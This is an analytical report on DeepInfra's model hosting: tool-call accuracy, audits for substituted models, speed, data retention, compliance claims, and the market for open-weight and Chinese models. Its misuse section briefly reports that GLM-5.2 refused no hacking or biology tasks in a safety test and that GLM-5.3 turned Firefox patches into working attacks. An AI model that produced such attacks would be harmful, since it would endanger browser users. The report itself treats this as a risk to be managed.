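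In results from 15 November 2025, all 1,365 of DeepInfra's tool calls on K2-0905 had the correct format. On K2 Thinking, another version of the model, only 1,800 of 2,071 did (86.9%), while Moonshot and Fireworks scored 100%. At that rate, if errors were independent and the agent didn't retry, about a quarter of tasks with ten tool calls would finish without a malformed call.

Moonshot also tested the free engine vLLM, which scored 87.2% on K2 Thinking, almost the same as DeepInfra. That suggests a shared software fault more than a weaker copy of the model. On K2-0905, vLLM scored only 76%, so DeepInfra had evidently fixed or avoided the problem there. One likely fix is guided encoding, which Moonshot recommends. It stops the model from writing anything that breaks the required format. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer trying to match Moonshot's results on vLLM also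 got poor scores at first.

DeepInfra passed the first measure on both models. The passing mark for K2 Thinking was 73% similarity. Moonshot's own API averaged only 76% when Moonshot repeated the test, because the model's choices are partly random.

DeepInfra's *Tool Calling* cites the perfect K2-0905 result as evidence that the company prioritizes accuracy, but doesn't mention K2 Thinking. Both results are a year old, and DeepInfra may have fixed the fault since.

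With Kimi K2.6, Moonshot released a broader successor, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. It checks the sampling settings, then tests images, mathematics, tool calls and coding. The mathematics test needs very long answers, which reveal rounding errors and cache faults that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers, so few customers will run it themselves. Moonshot promised a public leaderboard of hosts, but its announcement gives scores only for its own API.

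### Catching a substitute with statistics

A host could also deliberately serve a smaller or more heavily rounded model, and benchmarks are a poor way to detect this. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a full-precision Gemma 2 9B scored 28.8% on a set of hard science questions, give or take 4.7 points. A small loss from rounding would be hidden by that margin of error. An auditor would need roughly 20,000 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point drop from a score near 50%, even if the original model's exact score were known.

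*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that needs far fewer. The auditor runs the official weights and collects many replies to an ordinary prompt, then asks the API for a reply to the same prompt. The auditor gives each reply a numerical score and notes where the API's reply ranks among the official ones. If the host runs the same model in the same way, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over many prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and if they bunch together, the model or the way it is run probably differs.

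A simplified version that checks only the average rank shows how many prompts this takes:

number of prompts ≈ (2.8 × 0.289 ÷ shift in average rank)²

Here 0.289 is the standard deviation of evenly spread ranks, and 2.8 allows for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. If the substitute moves the average rank from 0.50 to 0.60, the auditor needs about 65 prompts. If the average moves only to 0.55, the auditor needs about 260.

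If a host swaps the model on only half of its requests, the shift is half as large and detecting it takes four times as many prompts. The paper tested this mixing with a four-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, and its method detected the swap more reliably than the alternatives. Using ordinary prompts also matters, because a dishonest host could recognise a special test and send it to the real model.

Such a test can show that the API differs from the reference, but not why, because a different sampling setting can produce the same result as a substitute model. The auditor also needs hardware that can run the original model, which for a trillion-parameter model costs far more than the API requests. DeepInfra doesn't appear to have published a test of this kind on its own models.

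### Speed

DeepInfra does much worse on speed than on accuracy. Artificial Analysis estimates minutes per task by dividing the number of tokens a typical task needs by the host's speed, including the initial wait. In its comparison of 15 hosts of gpt-oss-120b, DeepInfra took 86 minutes, about five times as long as the next slowest, Together AI. Cerebras, which makes its own chips, took less than one minute. DeepInfra was the second cheapest, at $0.087 per task, but the cheapest, CoreWeave, charged $0.073 and took 11 minutes.

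In one snapshot, DeepInfra was the slowest of 28 endpoints serving GLM-5.3, taking 26.7 minutes per task compared with 5.6 for the fastest. It charged $2.39 per task, about half what many other hosts charged. Some customers will accept the slower speed for the lower price, especially for work that runs overnight.

Delay before the answer matters more to the shop assistant from earlier. A shopper would wait 53 seconds for the first word of the answer from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at its highest reasoning setting, because the model reasons first. Among models that answer directly, Qwen3 30B starts in 0.4 seconds on DeepInfra and Llama 3.3 70B in 7.5 seconds.

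Fidanov argues that a slow result on a cheap shared endpoint "is usually the tradeoff working as designed", and that customers who need quick replies can rent dedicated GPUs. But hardly anyone publishes independent speed tests of dedicated GPUs, so buyers have to run their own.

The public data are not enough to tell whether DeepInfra's latency is "more predictable". Its average wait for a first answer on GLM-5.3 was 71 seconds in one snapshot and 111 in another. A proper test would compare the latency of the slowest 5% of requests with that of a typical request, both on DeepInfra and on hosts that rent their hardware.

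### Failed requests and posted faults

Of DeepInfra's 71 listings, 45 had no failed requests in the November snapshot, and six failed more than 5% of the time. gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3.1 Pro failed most often. Artificial Analysis counts rate limits and timeouts as failures along with errors, so some requests may have failed because DeepInfra was short of capacity or was restricting the tester's account. The customer still has to resend a failed request, and at a failure rate of 27.6%, a request needs 1.4 attempts on average.

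DeepInfra also posts faults on a status page, which the tracking site outages.live copies. On 19 November 2026, at 13:15 UTC, DeepInfra reported degraded performance on one model, Hy4-preview. When outages.live recorded the fault six minutes later, it was still open and DeepInfra had given no cause. The notice listed no other part of the service, so customers using a different model, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had no reason to notice the fault.

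The tracker counted 61 incidents in the 90 days to that date, on 17 separate days. The median lasted 59 minutes, and the longest on its chart lasted 3 hours and 27 minutes. Their seriousness depends on how many models each one affected. If each affected one model out of a hundred and lasted as long as the longest, they would add up to 0.1% of all the hours the hundred models were due to run. An outage of the whole service would be far more serious, and the count doesn't separate the two kinds.

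The status page also omits much of what customers experience. For example, it may never show a fault when a model rejects one request in six because of rate limits.

### DeepInfra's rankings of itself

DeepInfra publishes guides that rank it against its rivals. These are advertising, though they often contain real data. DeepInfra's *Top 5 GLM-5.2 Max API Providers Compared* (2026) names DeepInfra as its "overall recommended" host and supports this with figures that Artificial Analysis published on 17 November:

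| Host | Tokens per second | Seconds to first answer | Failed requests | Blended price per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiverse Computing | 111.0 | 19.8 | 0.0% | $0.10 |
| DeepInfra | 81.1 | 35.0 | 0.0% | $0.37 |
| CoreWeave | 214.1 | 10.8 | 2.3% | $0.46 |
| Z.ai, the developer | 66.2 | 29.6 | 0.0% | $0.90 |

Multiverse Computing was faster and cheaper than DeepInfra and had the same failure rate. DeepInfra had the longest wait for a first answer among the 14 endpoints measured. The guide's claim might still hold if DeepInfra's copy were more accurate, but the guide gives no accuracy scores for any host. On the newer GLM-5.3, Multiverse and DeepInfra both scored 96%.

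The guide also summarizes another DeepInfra ranking, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which advertises a "0% measured error rate". Artificial Analysis showed an error rate of 17.2% on 23 November. Both figures could be correct for different days, so buyers should check the current rate.

### What "zero data retention" leaves out

In DeepInfra's *Data privacy*, as it stood in May 2026, the company says it holds prompts only in memory while it processes them, deletes replies once it has sent them, and doesn't train on either. There are several exceptions:

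| Case | What happens to the content |
|---|---|
| Generated images | DeepInfra keeps them for a short time |
| Bulk requests | DeepInfra may store them on disk, encrypted, until shortly after it returns the results |
| Claude and Gemini models | Anthropic and Google receive the data and apply their own rules |
| Debugging and security | DeepInfra may log "a small portion of requests" |

The last exception matters most because it can apply to any customer. It is also hard to reconcile with DeepInfra's *Privacy Policy*, dated 15 August 2026, in which the company promises not to store prompts or replies without "explicit consent". DeepInfra also logs details such as each request's cost and settings. "Zero retention" is a reasonable summary of how DeepInfra normally handles text, but it is not literally true in every case.

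The promise is also common. In May, OpenRouter labeled about 40 of its 67 hosts, including DeepInfra, as having zero data retention. A router can record a host's policy or hold the host to a contract, but it can't inspect the host's machines.

### Keeping a prompt's cache for an hour

The KV cache complicates the promise further because it keeps something derived from the prompt after the request ends, even for customers who never asked for caching. The cache contains numbers calculated from the prompt, not the text itself, but they carry enough of the content for the model to continue the conversation. DeepInfra's *Prompt caching* says that the company reuses these caches automatically and that they expire after "a period of inactivity", without giving a length.

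On 5 August 2026, DeepInfra added an option to keep a cache for a guaranteed five minutes or one hour. DeepInfra's *Introducing Prompt Cache Retention* (2026) explains that the ordinary cache is "best-effort", because the system discards old entries when it is busy. To use the option, the customer adds a session label and a time limit to a request. At launch it worked on two models, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K2.7 Code.

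Storing a prompt this way costs 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour. On Nemotron 3 Ultra, each reuse then costs a fifth of the normal price. The one-hour option becomes cheaper than no caching on the second reuse, but if the ordinary cache already works 90% of the time, it takes 13 reuses to save money. According to DeepInfra's *Prompt Cache Retention*, the cache for Nemotron stores only whole blocks of 8,192 tokens, so it keeps 16,384 tokens of a 20,000-token prompt and the customer pays the full input price for the rest.

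The option can fit the privacy policy, because a customer who sets a time limit has arguably consented to storage for that long. It fits less well with the earlier statement that DeepInfra deletes data from memory once inference is complete. DeepInfra's documentation for the option doesn't mention zero retention or specify whether the cache stays in GPU memory, in the main processor's memory or on a solid-state drive. Storing it on a drive would conflict with the promise not to write prompts to disk, if DeepInfra counts a cache as prompt data.

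Microsoft's *Prompt caching* is more specific about the company's own service. It says the system usually clears in-memory caches after 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity and always within an hour of last use, and that another kind of caching lasts longer.

DeepInfra keeps each account's caches separate. If accounts shared a cache, one customer could check a guess at another's prompt by sending it and seeing whether the reply came unusually fast. But the shop's own customers all share the shop's account, so the shop has to keep them apart itself.

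Customers can partly test how long DeepInfra keeps their cached prompts. Each reply includes the number of input tokens that came from the cache, so a customer can resend a prompt after longer and longer gaps and see when reuse stops. A positive count proves that DeepInfra still had the cache, but a count of zero could mean either that DeepInfra deleted it or that the request went to a different machine.

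### What the certificates cover

SOC 2 is an American framework in which an independent auditor reports on a company's controls, such as limits on who can access customer data and procedures for responding to a breach. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are well designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of time, usually several months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages security risks, and an outside body can certify that a company meets it.

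Both are useful evidence that a company takes security seriously, but neither guarantees that it will avoid a breach or that it deletes every prompt. They also don't test whether an endpoint serves the advertised model. An audit may cover only some of a company's products or sites.

DeepInfra has given few details about its security compliance. Kanapin wrote that the company was "SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certified", while the August privacy policy says only that its measures "comply with" the two standards, which a company can claim without an audit. Neither text names an auditor or the type of SOC 2 report. OpenAI, by comparison, specifies that its SOC 2 examination was Type 2 and covered security, availability, confidentiality and privacy.

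The privacy policy also names Borisov, the chief executive, as DeepInfra's data protection officer. European law says a data protection officer's other duties must not conflict with the role, but a chief executive would be checking his own decisions about customer data. A business with sensitive data should ask DeepInfra for the full SOC 2 report, which would show its type and dates and which data centres the auditor examined.

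## Will demand for open-weight models and agents last?

DeepInfra could struggle if demand fell, even if it served its customers well. In its Series B press release, the company gave three reasons to expect demand to last: inference was becoming the main use of AI computing, open-weight models were catching up with closed ones, and agents were calling models around the clock.

### Inference's share of AI computing

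The consulting firm Deloitte expected inference to make up roughly two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025. DeepInfra cited this forecast and said people were still underestimating the shift.

Deloitte doesn't show a calculation for its numbers, and its only reference for them is the World Economic Forum's *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025), an article by Rodrigo Liang, chief executive of the AI chip maker SambaNova. Liang wrote that training had outweighed inference by about 2 to 1 in 2023, and that an "emerging consensus" expected the two to be roughly equal in 2025. He cited no data, and for 2026 he said only that inference would pull ahead. Extending his two points in a straight line puts inference's share at 58% in 2026, so Deloitte evidently expected the shift to speed up.

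Other estimates are lower. Gartner (2026) forecasts spending on rented AI infrastructure, and McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* models how much power data centres need. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, covers OpenAI. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) covers Anthropic.

| Source | What it measures | Period | Inference's share |
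|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | All AI computing | 2026 | About 67% |
| Gartner | Spending on rented AI infrastructure | 2026 | 55% |
| McKinsey | Power for AI in data centres | 2026 | About 50% |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's computing | 2025 | About 50% |
| Downing | Anthropic's spending on computing | First half of 2026 | Under 33% |

The McKinsey row is a projection from the firm's 2025 figures of 20.9 gigawatts for inference and 23.1 for training. McKinsey expects inference to grow 35% a year and training 22%, which would bring both to about 28 gigawatts in 2026. Even in 2030, it expects inference to make up only 60% of AI's power demand.

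OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the largest models, so they probably spend more on research than most companies do. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together use under half of the world's AI computing. If they use 45% of it and devote 40% of their share to inference, everyone else would have to devote 89% of theirs for inference to make up two-thirds of the world's total. That is possible because few other companies train large models, but it would leave little computing for training at those that do.

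Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Deloitte describes newer ways of improving a model after its initial training as a mix of training and inference, so one analyst could count the same work as training and another as inference.

Demand for inference could grow even if Deloitte is wrong. If total demand for computing doubled and inference stayed at half of it, demand for inference would double too. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. But much of that demand is for closed models, which DeepInfra can only resell.

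### How far open models lag

Borisov said in May that open-source models were "rapidly reaching parity" with proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparing models over several years. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now led overall with 368.

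The lag grows by a day for every day without a better open release. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 29 more days had passed by the time Raschka measured it. A fairer comparison between models uses the lag on the day each one's weights came out:

| Model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 130 |
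| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 2026 | 175 |

Llama was almost as close to the frontier in 2024 as Kimi was in 2026, so these five releases don't show open models steadily catching up. On a different index, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Dborin's *Prediction* extended a trend line to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka found a gap of 93 days on that date.

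The gap also depends on the task. In October, Epoch AI put open models six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months with older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI put the lag at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

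*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, compares Kimi K3 with closed models on several kinds of work. Kimi K3 came first at building web pages and scored 88.3 on command-line tasks, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. On professional knowledge work it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Open models did much worse at finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%. Mozilla notes that most of the scores in its comparison by type of work come from vendors.

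Open models are therefore not quite at parity with closed ones, but a lag of three or four months matters only for work that closed models have just become able to do. Mozilla estimated in September, using a simplified analysis, that only tasks taking a person between eight and twelve hours required a closed model. Both kinds of model could do shorter tasks, and neither could do longer ones. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that most corporate AI work doesn't need the smartest model available. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive automation, and treats their long-term prospects as a question of economics more than ability.

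Mozilla's survey of developers is encouraging for companies that host open models. It found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. The most common complaints included computing costs (27%) and the difficulty of deployment and scaling (23%), both of which DeepInfra's service is meant to address. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

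### Most of the tokens, less of the money

Developers on OpenRouter have already moved to open models. These models' share of tokens rose from about a third in late 2025, according to Aubakirova and Midha, to 69.1% by mid-2026, according to Tunguz. Tunguz cautions that open models are still only a fraction of inference as a whole.

Spending looks very different. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) multiplied each developer's tokens by its average price over four weeks to mid-April:

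| Developer | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Average price per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.3% | 46.3% | About $8.00 |
| Google | 13.3% | 7.0% | $1.12 |
| Xiaomi | 13.0% | 9.0% | $1.47 |
| Qwen | 12.7% | 4.6% | $0.77 |

The other figures imply that Anthropic's customers paid roughly ten times as much per token as users of Alibaba's Qwen models. But customers who want cheap tokens don't necessarily need an open model. Google's Gemini models are closed, like Anthropic's, and cost less on average than Xiaomi's.

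The contrast was just as strong on November 27. Vantage estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Anthropic's service on Amazon's cloud together received half of the spending through the router that day but handled no more than about 8% of the tokens. DeepInfra handled 7.8% of the tokens and received 1.6% of the spending. Its true share of spending was probably even lower, because this ranking overstates its revenue.

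When a customer moves a job from Claude to an open model at a tenth of the price, nine-tenths of the spending disappears. So DeepInfra could win much less revenue from such moves than customers now spend on closed models. Demand for open models would have to grow enormously for their hosts to earn what Anthropic earns now.

### Why an agent makes so many calls

Suppose the online shop from earlier asks an agent to find out why its checkout sometimes charges people twice. The model receives the request and a list of tools it may use, and replies with a command to search the code. A program runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The model then replies with a command to open a file, and the cycle repeats.

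Each step needs its own call because the model can't choose what to do next until it has seen the previous result. Ten searches, fifteen file reads, ten edits and fifteen test runs make 50 calls. A harder bug, or a second agent checking the first one's work, could easily double that.

Because each call resends the whole conversation, most of the input is repeated text. If every call adds the same amount, n calls send n(n + 1) ÷ 2 portions, of which only n are new, so:

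repeated share of input = 1 − 2 ÷ (number of calls + 1)

The table below assumes that each call adds 2,000 tokens and produces 400 output tokens, and that the host caches all repeated text. The charges are based on DeepInfra's late-November promotional prices for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Calls in the task | Input tokens | Repeated | Charge for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30,000 | 67% | 0.16 cents |
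| 50 | 2.55 million | 96% | 2.3 cents |
| 100 | 10.1 million | 98% | 6.0 cents |

Going from 50 calls to 100 quadruples the tokens but raises the charge only 2.6-fold, so a host's token count grows faster than its revenue when agents take on longer tasks.

### The 30% figure

DeepInfra estimated in May that nearly 30% of its weekly tokens came from agents like OpenClaw. That would be about 1.5 trillion tokens a week. SiliconANGLE wrote "more than 30%" the same day, but the company's own wording is safer. DeepInfra didn't explain how it identifies agents' requests. Agents' share of its revenue was probably smaller because their requests repeat so much text.

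No outside count of DeepInfra's agent traffic seems to exist, but cache data suggest that agents probably accounted for well over 30% of its router traffic by 27 November. On that day, 95.7% of the input to the October version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which made up most of that traffic, came from the cache. By the formula above, tasks of about 45 calls would produce that rate, just below DeepInfra's range of 50 to 100. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a customer who sends thousands of short questions with the same long instructions would produce a similar rate. DeepInfra's direct customers may also behave differently from the router's.

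Agents clearly use a lot of tokens, but there is much less evidence that they provide the "continuous" demand DeepInfra described. An agent may run all night, but its owner can send the next task to a different host. DeepInfra's router traffic also swung widely in the autumn.

Agent software can also become less wasteful. If the checkout agent replaced its history with a short summary after 25 calls, it would send about 1.3 million tokens over the whole task instead of 2.55 million, and might fix the bug just as well.

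Supply is growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general. If demand grows more slowly than the capacity to run agents, hosts will have to cut prices to fill their machines.

### Dependence on Chinese models

The open models that developers choose are mostly Chinese. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese, according to Mozilla. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese models accounted for more than 60% of OpenRouter's traffic, while the American share had fallen from roughly 70% to 30% in a year.

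American companies have switched too. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported in July that Chinese models had accounted for more than 30% of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter in every week since 8 February, peaking at 46%, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Later that month, eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) gave Bloomberg's figure of roughly 60% and another estimate of 63% for the first week of July. The 63% and the 46% are hard to reconcile because they cover nearly the same period. The analysts may have defined a US company or a Chinese model differently. All of these figures come from a single router whose users change models unusually quickly, so they don't establish how much American business as a whole relies on Chinese AI.

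Demand for open-weight models comes mainly from their price. An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that Chinese open models were 60% to 90% cheaper than the leading American ones. Some customers would avoid Chinese models if their data had to leave the United States. According to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, many start-ups use the models through hosting companies to keep their users' data in the country. DeepInfra has American data centres, so it is well placed to sell to these start-ups.

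The same position exposes it to policy in Washington. In September 2026, US agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in an advisory about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The advisory doesn't stop American companies from hosting the finished models, but it gives supporters of a ban another argument. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in the introduction to its September report that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it" in the previous six weeks.

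A ban on hosting Chinese weights would hurt DeepInfra badly. On 27 November, the October version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash alone brought in about 48% of its estimated router revenue, and other Chinese models added to that. Having already downloaded the files wouldn't exempt DeepInfra from the ban. As an American company with known data centres, it is much easier to regulate than a programmer running the same model at home.

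A narrower rule could help DeepInfra. If the government barred American companies from using services run by Chinese firms but still let them use the published weights, those companies would need another host. On 27 November, DeepSeek's and Tencent's own services handled 10.75 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, four times DeepInfra's volume. Only some of that came from American companies, but even a quarter of the total would have doubled DeepInfra's traffic.

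Tighter controls on distillation would work more slowly. If Chinese developers rely heavily on American models' outputs, losing access to those outputs would weaken or delay their next models. DeepInfra could keep serving the old ones, but customers would have more reason to pay for closed models.

### Who can stop misuse

A company that keeps its model's weights private can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but once it publishes the weights, it can't do these things on machines it doesn't run. It can still train the model to refuse requests, though some developers do little of this. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in a test by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

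The newer GLM-5.3, which DeepInfra also hosts, can develop serious cyberattacks. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's source code before most users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, each costing roughly $1,000 and requiring only one click from the victim.

If someone tried this through DeepInfra, DeepInfra would be best placed to stop it, because Z.ai wouldn't see the requests. Anthropic, however, also sees requests to the Claude models that DeepInfra resells.

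DeepInfra's privacy promise makes that job harder. A host that deletes prompts right after answering them can block a suspicious request while it is running, but has little to investigate afterwards. That may be partly why DeepInfra reserves the right to log some requests. A stricter duty to detect misuse would probably force it to keep more data, which would weaken one of its main selling points.

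### American alternatives

DeepInfra's dependence on Chinese models would matter less if American developers released comparable ones. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December, and Raschka ranks it as the best American open-weight model. On 3 December, Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier, 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A customer who had to give up Chinese models would therefore lose about three months of progress, which would hardly be noticeable in a shop assistant.

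Cost would be a bigger problem. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and activates 55 billion for each token, over three times as many as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses to write one. DeepInfra could offer Ergo to customers who need a strong model, but it would be an expensive replacement for the small, heavily discounted model that now accounts for most of DeepInfra's router traffic. Nvidia's Nemotron models and OpenAI's gpt-oss may suit some of those customers better.

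### Will developers keep giving models away?

Open-weight models are expensive to train, and a developer may earn nothing when another company hosts them. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) describes one way to recover some of the cost. Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November, which made it the only seller for up to twelve days. If developers extended that period to three months, hosts like DeepInfra would always get new models three months late.

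Moonshot also has a reason to keep releasing its models' weights. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Releasing the weights lets other companies serve the customers Moonshot can't. This is good for DeepInfra while Chinese developers are short of GPUs, but if they get enough, they may prefer to keep the customers for themselves.

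Some developers already host their own open-weight models. DeepSeek's and Tencent's services were the two largest hosts on OpenRouter on 27 November, with 29% of the tokens between them. A developer with its own service might sell below cost to promote a new model, or charge more once customers depend on it. In August, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, depending on the model. Mozilla calls this the first list-price rise for an open model. Such a rise makes it easier for rival hosts to compete on price, but the developer can reverse it.

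Closed models are getting cheaper, and the best open ones are not always cheap. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison noted. In July, OpenRouter's analyst described a saving of 60% to 90% from using open models, but by October there was no saving compared with at least one closed rival. Other hosts can undercut Moonshot now that the weights are public, but they have to run a very large model, and OpenAI can cut its own price again in response.
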